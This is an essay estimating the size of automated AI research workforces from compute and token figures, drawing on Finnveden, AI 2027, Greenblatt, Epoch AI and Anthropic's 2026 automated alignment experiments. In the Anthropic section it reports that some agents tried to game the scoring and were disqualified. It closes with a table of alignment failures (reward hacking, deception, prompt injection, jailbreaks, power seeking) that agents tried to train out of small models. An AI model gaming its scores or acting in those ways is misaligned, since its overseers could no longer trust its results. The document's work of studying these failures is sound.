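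The estimate could be far too high and the copies would still put in more hours than people do now. Six hundred researchers working eight-hour days together do an average of 200 seconds of research every second. For the copies to do only that much with 23 million tokens per second, each second of research would have to take 115,000 tokens, or 1,150 times Finnveden's figure. For them to only match 3,000 researchers, it would have to take 23,000 tokens. These are still gross counts.

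### Finnveden's other caveats

A single exchange rate between tokens and research time is unrealistic because AI models have different talents from people. A model may need ten tokens per researcher-second for some tasks and be unable to do others at all. Finnveden thought it might be more realistic to assume that AI will automate tasks one at a time and that each task takes little compute once AI can do it. On that view, extra copies help only until the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research.

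Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that technical execution is becoming cheap while two other parts of the job remain hard to automate: turning a vague concern about AI into a precise question, and deciding which lines of research matter. Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026. If so, the 15,000 researchers would resemble a very large engineering staff with no more senior scientists than before. Carlsmith is more hopeful that automated empirical research could help a great deal in automating the conceptual part.

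Finnveden also distinguishes a model that is safe from one that developers can be confident is safe. A careful group would need that confidence before giving the copies important work. Without it, the group might use even a perfectly trustworthy model only for small tasks, or replace it with a weaker model that the group understands better. If the weaker model needed ten times as many tokens for the same research, the workforce would shrink to the figure in the bottom row of the table. More alignment research in advance, or more people to supervise the copies, could increase the amount of work the group can safely hand over.

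The model would be extremely valuable, and rivals who stole it would catch up at once. A group that expected six months of research from its copies might get none. Finnveden points out that the group's main effect would then have been to help less cautious developers build superintelligence sooner. He concludes that such a project would need exceptional information security.

Keeping the model secret would also be expensive. A developer that doesn't sell access to its model may be unable to pay for the training, but selling access is likely to reveal something about how it built the model. Finnveden therefore thought the pause could require broad support inside the company, commitments made in advance, or regulation. The sums have grown since 2023. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and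 OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute over the year. At those rates, six months of compute would cost a company $20 billion to $25 billion, and it would earn nothing from any chips it gave to alignment research.

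## The AI 2027 forecast: 300,000 copies at about twenty times human speed

Finnveden guessed that each stream would run at 50 tokens a second, then calculated how many streams the chips in his estimate could support. A developer can also choose the speed, and a 2025 forecast shows what the developer would give up to run copies faster. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published that April. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December.

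Romeo Dean co-wrote AI 2027 and wrote its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (2025). He expected a leading AI company to have about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and 15 million by the end of the year. The company would use 6% of them to run AI researchers and the rest mainly for training, experiments and customers. That 6% would support 300,000 copies producing 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, and 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second each by the end of the year. Dean calls the 6% share a best guess and the copy and speed figures an informed but uncertain forecast.

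The scenario puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. A copy that produces 230 tokens a second is about 17 times as fast as a person, which Dean rounds to 20. If a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought, 300,000 copies running around the clock match about 15.5 million people working eight-hour days. At Finnveden's rate of 100 tokens per second of a researcher's work, the figure would be about 2 million.

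Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. In November 2026, however, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

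### Why copies share chips

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token it produces. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move in a second, often limits a language model's speed more than arithmetic does. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move about 3.3 terabytes a second. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates that the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If the weights fill that memory, a copy on the chip can produce at most about 41 tokens a second.

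Copies of the same model can share one read of the weights from memory, as in Steinhardt's A100 example. The batch size is the number of copies a chip serves together.

But each copy also has a stored context, called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Copies working on different problems have different contexts, and the chip has to read each one separately for every new token. A larger batch therefore spreads the time spent reading the weights over more copies but doesn't reduce the time spent reading each copy's context.

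Dean's early-2027 model has 10 trillion parameters in 250 layers, and each copy keeps an average of 20,000 tokens in its context. For each token and layer, the model would store two lists of 50,000 numbers. Dean assumes that a common technique for sharing these numbers within the network cuts them to a tenth, and that each number takes half a byte:

stored context = 20,000 × 250 × 2 × 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes

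### Two extremes for 1,000 chips

Dean imagines that the company will have its own chip for running models by 2027. The chip would have 100 times the arithmetic capacity of an H100, 200 times the bandwidth (720 terabytes a second) and 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model's weights would take up 5 terabytes at half a byte per parameter.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on each chip. The weights take 5 terabytes and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes, enough for 440 stored contexts. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the contexts, a total of 16 terabytes, and it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

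To run each copy as fast as is practical, the company spreads the model over ten chips and has them serve only ten copies. The ten chips can together read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each round of tokens requires reading only about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. However, a thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies.

Dean's method amounts to this formula:

tokens per second for each copy = (chips in the group × 720) ÷ (5 + 0.025 × copies in the group)

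The first and last rows of the table are Dean's two extremes, and the middle rows apply the formula to settings in between.

| Chips in each group | Copies in each group | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
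| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fastest setting produces about one-fifteenth of the slow setting's total output because the chips must move more data for each token. At the slow setting, they move about 36 gigabytes per token. At the fastest, they read the full 5 terabytes of weights for only ten tokens, or about 530 gigabytes per token.

Output falls most at the highest speeds. Going from 45 to 230 tokens a second reduces a company's output by only about 13%, so Clymer's assumption that copies trade for speed one for one is nearly right over that range. Going from 960 to 1,350 raises the speed by 40% but cuts output by 86%. The second row matches Dean's forecast for early 2027, when the company has 4,000 of these chips and could run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.

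Dean chose this middle setting by assuming that the company would value speed and number of copies about equally, and expected a shift towards speed in 2028 as additional copies became less useful. For alignment research, the choice depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. In a six-month freeze, a copy could do about five years of one person's sequential work at 45 tokens a second, or about 26 years at 230 tokens a second, again counting its tokens as equal to human thought. The faster setting looks better for most purposes because it reduces total output only slightly.

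### What the memory calculation leaves out

The number of copies depends heavily on how much context each one stores. An agent that has spent days on a research project may need far more than 20,000 tokens of code, results and notes. With 200,000 tokens, its stored context would take up 250 gigabytes, and 1,000 chips would run 44,000 copies at the slow setting instead of 440,000. Some newer designs need much less storage. Erdil describes how DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, compresses its stored context, which requires more arithmetic.

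Dean also assumes that the model works well with each number stored in half a byte. If each number needs a full byte, the weights and contexts double in size, and a chip has room for 120 copies instead of 440.

Arithmetic could also become a limit. At the slow setting, a model that uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the full rated capacity of the 1,000 chips at that precision. Erdil assumes that chips sustain at most 70% of their rated speed, so about 30% of the output would be lost. A sparse model would avoid this problem, such as Dean's example of one that costs as much to run as a 10-trillion-parameter model but uses only 2.5 trillion parameters per token.

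The company may not have the imagined chip. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip of 2025 and 2026, has 2.5 times the arithmetic capacity of an H100 but only 2.2 times the bandwidth. If the company's 400,000 H100-equivalents for AI researchers were B200s, they would have less than half the bandwidth that Dean assumes. Cerebras's largest chip can move 21,000 terabytes a second but holds only 44 gigabytes. The company would need more than 110 of them, at $2 million to $3 million each, to hold one set of the model's weights.

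A more serious weakness of the high speeds is that Dean's fast setting assumes communication between chips takes no time. When several chips share a model, they must exchange results about four times per layer, and each exchange must finish before the next calculation can begin. A model with 250 layers therefore needs about 1,000 exchanges per token. Dean was fairly confident that this communication would not change the trade-off much.

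Erdil's work, published two months later, suggests otherwise: when companies run models on many chips, communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Erdil assumes that a message takes about a microsecond to pass between neighbouring H100s and gives a simple formula for the total delay. For Dean's model, the formula gives a communication delay of 2 milliseconds per token with four chips and 4.3 milliseconds with ten. But generating 1,350 tokens a second leaves only 0.74 milliseconds per token in total.

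Adding these delays reduces each copy's speed from 1,350 tokens a second to about 200 in the fast setting, where ten chips serve ten copies, and from 230 to about 160 in the middle setting, where four chips serve 300. The fast setting would then be only about a quarter faster than the middle one, and the company would get less than 2% as many tokens from the same hardware.

Better links between chips would shorten the delays. Developers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. With both improvements, Dean's 230 tokens a second seems plausible for 2027 if the chip exists. H100s would be far too slow. Erdil finds that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size, which implies about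 11 tokens a second for a dense model with 10 trillion parameters, slightly slower than human thought.

### What a freeze would keep

Dean's figures for early 2027 describe one model on a given set of chips, so they carry over directly to a freeze. The figures for later quarters also depend on new models:

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips for AI researchers | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
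|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

Dean's own summary describes the year-end workforce as a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would take about 2.6 times as many tokens as the last row provides.

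Total output grows by a factor of 3.7 over the year because the company has 2.5 times as many chips by the end and each chip produces about 1.5 times as many tokens. Under a capability freeze, the company could still add the extra chips. If it froze the first-quarter model and ran it on all 10,000 chips, it would have 750,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. That is more copies than Dean forecast for the end of the year, but each would be about half as fast.

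A freeze that allowed smaller models of equal ability would also keep some of the remaining growth. The gain is modest, since a model a fifth the size increases each chip's output by only about half. This is probably because the stored contexts, which make up most of the data the chips move, do not shrink with the weights.

Freezing capability would forgo the improvement in ability. The first-quarter model is a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers in AI research but works faster and more cheaply. By the third quarter, the company has a model that is better than any human at every part of the research, and by the fourth it has superintelligence. In Dean's table, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4 in the first quarter and 2,000 in the last. The number of tokens grows less than fourfold, which can explain little of that difference.

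Agent-3, which appears in the scenario in March 2027, is the closest match to a near-automation model. It writes excellent code but has weaker research taste, the ability to judge what to study and which experiments to run. OpenBrain therefore keeps its human researchers, and in June its research would still be half as fast without them.

AI 2027 has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 running at 30 times human speed in March. The supplement's 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed would do the same total amount of work. AI 2027 counts the 200,000 copies as only 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster, or one coder for every four copies. This comparison covers only coding, so a developer planning a freeze would have to discount further for research taste.

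### Greenblatt's 20,000 top researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a smaller and faster workforce in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined a company that had fully automated its AI research and had "20,000 AIs in parallel instances, each running at 50x speed". Each would be as good as the best human research scientists and engineers.

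Greenblatt started from a training run of 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP, which he expected developers could afford in about 2029 or 2030. He estimated that the resulting model could do the work of 100 million people, already allowing for it never sleeping. He reduced this to 10 million because the model might have to compute for a long time to reach human level, and then to 1 million because matching the best researchers might take still more computation.

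He then asked how fast each copy would work:

- It would think 5 times as fast as a person at any given moment.
- It would work around the clock, which makes it another 3 times as fast.
- It could hand easy subtasks to a weaker, quicker model, which adds a factor of 2.
- Copies could divide up a task better than people can, for another factor of 2.

These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounded down to 50. Since running copies faster means running fewer of them, he divided the 1 million by 50 and got 20,000. By comparison, OpenAI might have 2,000 to 5,000 researchers by then, whom he considered equivalent to 200 to 400 of the very best.

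Greenblatt estimates that his AI copies would do as much work as 1 million top researchers, and AI 2027 forecasts that its 50,000 fast coders would do as much as 1.5 million top programmers. The similarity between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on guesses about how many copies it takes to match an excellent human, and Greenblatt called his own estimates "trashy".

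He also expected the company to run the AI workers on about a fifth of the computing power it set aside for algorithmic research, and experiments on the rest. He didn't say whether the original 100 million allowed for this. If that figure is for a company that uses all its computers to run workers, the 20,000 would fall to 4,000 or fewer.

Greenblatt's workforce also resembles the freeze proposal less than Agent-3 does. His copies can do everything the best scientists do, whereas a near-automation model still needs people for some of the work. A developer that froze capability earlier might have a similar number of copies but could not count each one as a top scientist.

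The first capable model might also be very expensive to run. Greenblatt considered a case in which an AI that can replace a research engineer initially costs $10 million to $20 million a year in computing power. At $10 million each, 1,000 copies would cost $10 billion a year (he said $100 billion, apparently a slip). Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Greenblatt also considered a cost of $100 million each, at which $10 billion a year would pay for only 100 copies, fewer than the 600 people in the low baseline.

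Greenblatt thought such high costs would be temporary, because developers can usually quickly train a smaller model to imitate an expensive one. If a freeze began as soon as the ability appeared and did not allow this training, the company might be left with a few hundred AI researchers instead of many thousands.

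## Epoch AI's 2025 count: seven million digital workers on OpenAI's computers

In October 2025, Epoch AI researchers Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" running GPT-5, the leading model it was selling at the time. Their 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. Finnveden, Dean and Greenblatt made similar calculations, but for companies and models that did not yet exist.

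One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches what a person does in an eight-hour day, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The count of 7 million therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI could have taken over 7 million jobs, because people could do many tasks that GPT-5 could not, however long it ran.

The restriction still matters for newer models. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A near-automation model would come closer, so this kind of count would be more meaningful during a freeze than it was for GPT-5.

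### How many tokens OpenAI could produce

The researchers estimated the supply of tokens once from OpenAI's hardware and once from its customers' use of it.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44% of this, or 480,000, ran models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments. At their rated speed, 480,000 H100s can do about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day. Finnveden had assumed that chips reach about half their rated speed. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30%, and estimated about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

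Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by these figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which it rounded to 10 to 100 trillion.

The usage estimate starts from the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT handled each day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, it would have handled about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, ChatGPT produced 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion.

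Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. That is nearly ten times the supply Finnveden had calculated for his cautious group.

The usage estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the size of GPT-5 or the efficiency of the chips, though it does depend on the average message length. The assumed average of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than an ordinary chat reply, so it presumably includes reasoning that users never see. If the true average were 1,000 tokens, the estimate would fall to 5 trillion tokens.

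Epoch AI also compared its result with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI gives 35 trillion). This comparison is weaker than it looks because Google's count may include the tokens its models read as well as those they wrote. Epoch AI judged in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that a later Google total very likely included both. If the models read eight tokens for every one they write, as that article assumes, only about 3.5 trillion of Google's 32 trillion daily tokens would be written ones.

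### From tokens to workers

One of the researchers' two conversions uses the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, the rate Steinhardt used, a person thinks about 182,000 words in eight hours, or roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much as a token of human thought. The other conversion instead uses measurements from METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR gives models software tasks, such as debugging a program, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of human work would therefore take GPT-5 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

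The researchers mixed the two conversions because the number of AI tokens equivalent to a human token depends heavily on the task, and they did not want to rely entirely on one kind of task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it needs many more for METR's software tasks.

The table shows the conversions, all for a supply of 19 trillion tokens a day. The third row is calculated backwards from the published median.

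| Basis | Tokens per hour of human work | Tokens per second of human work | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 30,000 | 8 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 100,000 | 28 | 24 million |
| Published median | 340,000 | 94 | 7 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 1 million | 278 | 2.4 million |

The median is close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed conversion seems to have had little effect on it. The conversion probably did more to raise the top of the interval to 300 million.

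The METR figures also provide some support for Finnveden's guess that 100 tokens would match one second of a researcher's work. That equals 360,000 tokens an hour, which is near the middle of the measured range. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 post on the personal blog 01.me, assumes that each AI worker produces 100 tokens a second, about the speed of leading agents at the time, and works 40 hours a week.

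That post counts 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, slightly fewer than Epoch AI had counted at OpenAI alone. Both counts assume almost the same number of tokens per worker, so the difference must come from the supply of tokens. At 57.6 million tokens a month each, 6.8 million workers would use about 13 trillion tokens a day, compared with Epoch AI's 19 trillion for OpenAI.

Reported AI use at work also falls within the METR-based range of 800,000 to 8 million output tokens a day. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. Meta's employees used an average of about 1 million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. But both figures measure how much AI people use alongside their own work, which may differ from the amount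 needed to replace them.

### What an hour on METR's tasks represents

METR summarises a model's ability with a measure called the 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR found a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

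Epoch AI estimated the tokens for a working day by multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight. This is reasonable if the day consists of eight separate one-hour jobs. But a single job that takes a person eight hours was well beyond GPT-5's time horizon, and the model would often have failed at it no matter how many tokens it used. The 7 million digital workers were therefore best suited to assignments of an hour or two.

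Failed attempts also use tokens. On tasks of a length where a model succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average for each success, and someone has to check which attempt worked. If Epoch AI's range is based on single attempts, the number of workers would be about half as large for tasks of that length.

METR's human times are for professionals who don't know the codebase. Someone who has worked on a project for months would often finish sooner. An hour's work by an experienced alignment researcher on familiar code might therefore correspond to more than an hour on METR's scale, and so to more tokens.

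GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens, so a task that takes a person an hour cost $1 to $10. Epoch AI suggests that a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for that hour. At GPT-5's prices, the hours that 600 researchers work in a day would cost $4,800 to $48,000.

Epoch AI didn't say how fast the workers would be. If each copy produces 100 tokens a second, 220 million tokens a second would support about 2.2 million copies running around the clock.

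### An error in the comparison with the brain

Epoch AI contrasted its method with an older one, which Clymer also used. The older method divides computing power by the amount needed to match a human brain. Assuming 10²⁵ FLOP a day and a brain that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, Epoch AI got about 100,000 workers this way, "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate.

The stated inputs give a much smaller gap. 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for about 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. The count of seven million is about 60 times that.

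The two estimates also use different working days. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, while each of the 7 million workers puts in eight hours a day. Converted to eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20.

A gap of 500 would fit a count of 50 million to 60 million. The subtitle of Denain and colleagues' post also puts the number in the "tens of millions", although the main text gives 7 million. The gap and the subtitle may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation with a higher median.

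### The same calculation with newer estimates of computing power

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover the five largest AI developers at the end of 2025. The median for OpenAI is 1.743 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. This agrees well with the earlier count's 1.1 million. OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024, and steady exponential growth from there to 1.743 million would have passed 1.2 million at the start of October 2025.

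The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million chips. Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to guess how much of their parent companies' computing power they receive. DeepMind's share of Google's total could be from a third to two-thirds.

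The table calculates each developer's workforce by dividing its computing power by 1.1 million and multiplying the result by 7 million workers. SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI. The last three columns show 1% of the workforce, as a number and as a multiple of the low and high baselines for human researchers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Digital workers | 1% of workers | Multiple of 600 people | Multiple of 3,000 people |
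|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11.1 million | 111,000 | 185 | 37 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10.1 million | 101,000 | 168 | 34 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7.6 million | 76,000 | 126 | 25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6.3 million | 63,000 | 106 | 21 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.9 million | 39,000 | 65 | 13 |

The 1% is only an illustration, since the share alignment work would receive is a separate question. At that share, OpenAI's chips would support a gross count of about 111,000 researchers. Scaling up the original interval in the same way gives a range of 630,000 to 475 million workers. Even 1% of the lower figure is 6,300, about 11 times the low baseline and twice the high one.

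Only the number of chips is new in this calculation. The other inputs remain those of October 2025:

- **Share of chips that run models.** The table keeps the 44% for every developer. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between running models and research. A 50% share would raise OpenAI's workforce to 12.7 million. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so 44% may be too high for it.
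- **Efficiency of the chips.** The 2026 estimates cover how much capacity each developer had available, and Epoch AI did not model how heavily the developers used it.
- **Computation per token and tokens per hour of work.** Both still describe GPT-5. A larger model would need more computation for each token, while a more capable one might need fewer tokens for the same task.

The chip counts are a year old. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to more than triple during 2026, which would raise its digital workforce above 33 million. Anthropic added about 280,000 H100-equivalents when it began renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026. The Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. At the table's rate, these two additions would support about 3 million more digital workers.

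### Agents with long contexts produce fewer tokens

The work AI models do has also changed since the original count. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that agents working through many steps with long contexts now make up most of the traffic on commercial AI services. In April 2026, OpenAI's business customers spent more on agents than on ChatGPT, and possibly more than OpenAI's total revenue from ChatGPT. Counting ChatGPT messages would therefore miss much of the work the chips now do.

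Long contexts reduce the number of tokens a chip can produce, as in Dean's forecast. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main AI chips of 2025, could produce with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so Blackwell chips accounted for about 8 million. Each H100-equivalent would then produce about 2,500 tokens a second with the shortest input and 63 with the longest. The 2025 count implies about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent.

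The comparison is rough because Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 are different models, but it suggests that the 2025 figure is reasonable for short and medium contexts and about seven times too high for agents that keep 128,000 tokens in context. That correction would reduce OpenAI's 11.1 million digital workers to about 1.5 million. One percent of them would be 15,000, which is 25 times the low baseline and five times the high one.

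A later estimate from the same group is based on memory supply instead of arithmetic capacity. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The result, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 million to 171 million agents operating at once on the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

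If the world's stock of chips triples in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 180 million H100-equivalents. Li and Bye's count would then work out to roughly 0.2 to 1 agent per H100-equivalent. The 2025 count implies about five workers running around the clock on each one, or 5 to 27 times as many. Part of the gap arises because Li and Bye count each agent as one worker even if it works much faster than a person.

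At 0.2 to 1 agent per H100-equivalent, the chips that OpenAI used to run models at the end of 2025 would do as much work as about 400,000 to 2.2 million people working eight-hour days. One percent of that capacity equals 4,000 to 22,000 people, which is 7 to 36 times the low baseline and 1.4 to 7 times the high baseline.

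## Anthropic's 2026 experiments: what an hour of automated alignment research costs and achieves

Epoch AI's count relied mainly on software tasks to convert tokens into human work. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research itself, and reported the agents' hourly cost. In April, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours at about $22 an hour and far outperformed two human researchers on the same problem. In August, teams of five agents, each costing about $4 an hour excluding the cost of experiments, beat the proposals of 28 researchers who earned $150 an hour.

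At those prices, $100 million would buy either 2,200 to 12,500 years of work by agents or about 330 years of work by humans. However, both experiments used tasks that can be graded by their outcomes, and neither gave the humans the same opportunities as the agents.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weaker model stands in for the human. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and researchers look for ways to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

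In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

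The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of them recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked for five days with access to the code for those methods, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, puts the cost at about $18,000 for tokens and model training.

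If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate in the August study, their time would have cost $16,800, not counting the cost of their experiments. The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar amount of money, although they took seven times as many hours.

The humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. This let them pick out methods that happened to suit the test data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Some agents tried to game the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

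Several of the agents' methods are simple. One scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them. Another scored 0.75 by discarding the half of the examples whose labels fit worst with the student's internal representation of the data. Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful directions to fail. They also found that checking the agents' solutions took much less time than coming up with their own would have.

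### How well the April methods transferred

The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it scored about twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at the programming task. It relied on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

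A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, improved the model's score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues describe had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, not 0.97. They suspect they measured the model's initial preferences too crudely for the method to work. The trial tested only one idea, so it is weak evidence about the agents' other ideas.

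In 800 hours of work, the agents therefore almost completely solved a small problem but did not measurably improve a commercial model. A human research project can easily end the same way. But a count of researcher-equivalents based on the score on the original problem would overstate the value of the agents' time.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader set of problems in August. For each of ten alignment failures, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters).

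Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. The agent then received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from training on the test data or on answers from a stronger model.

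The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gets 40%, and a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero overall, even if it improves the others.

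The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen and colleagues report the following results:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
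| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
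| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
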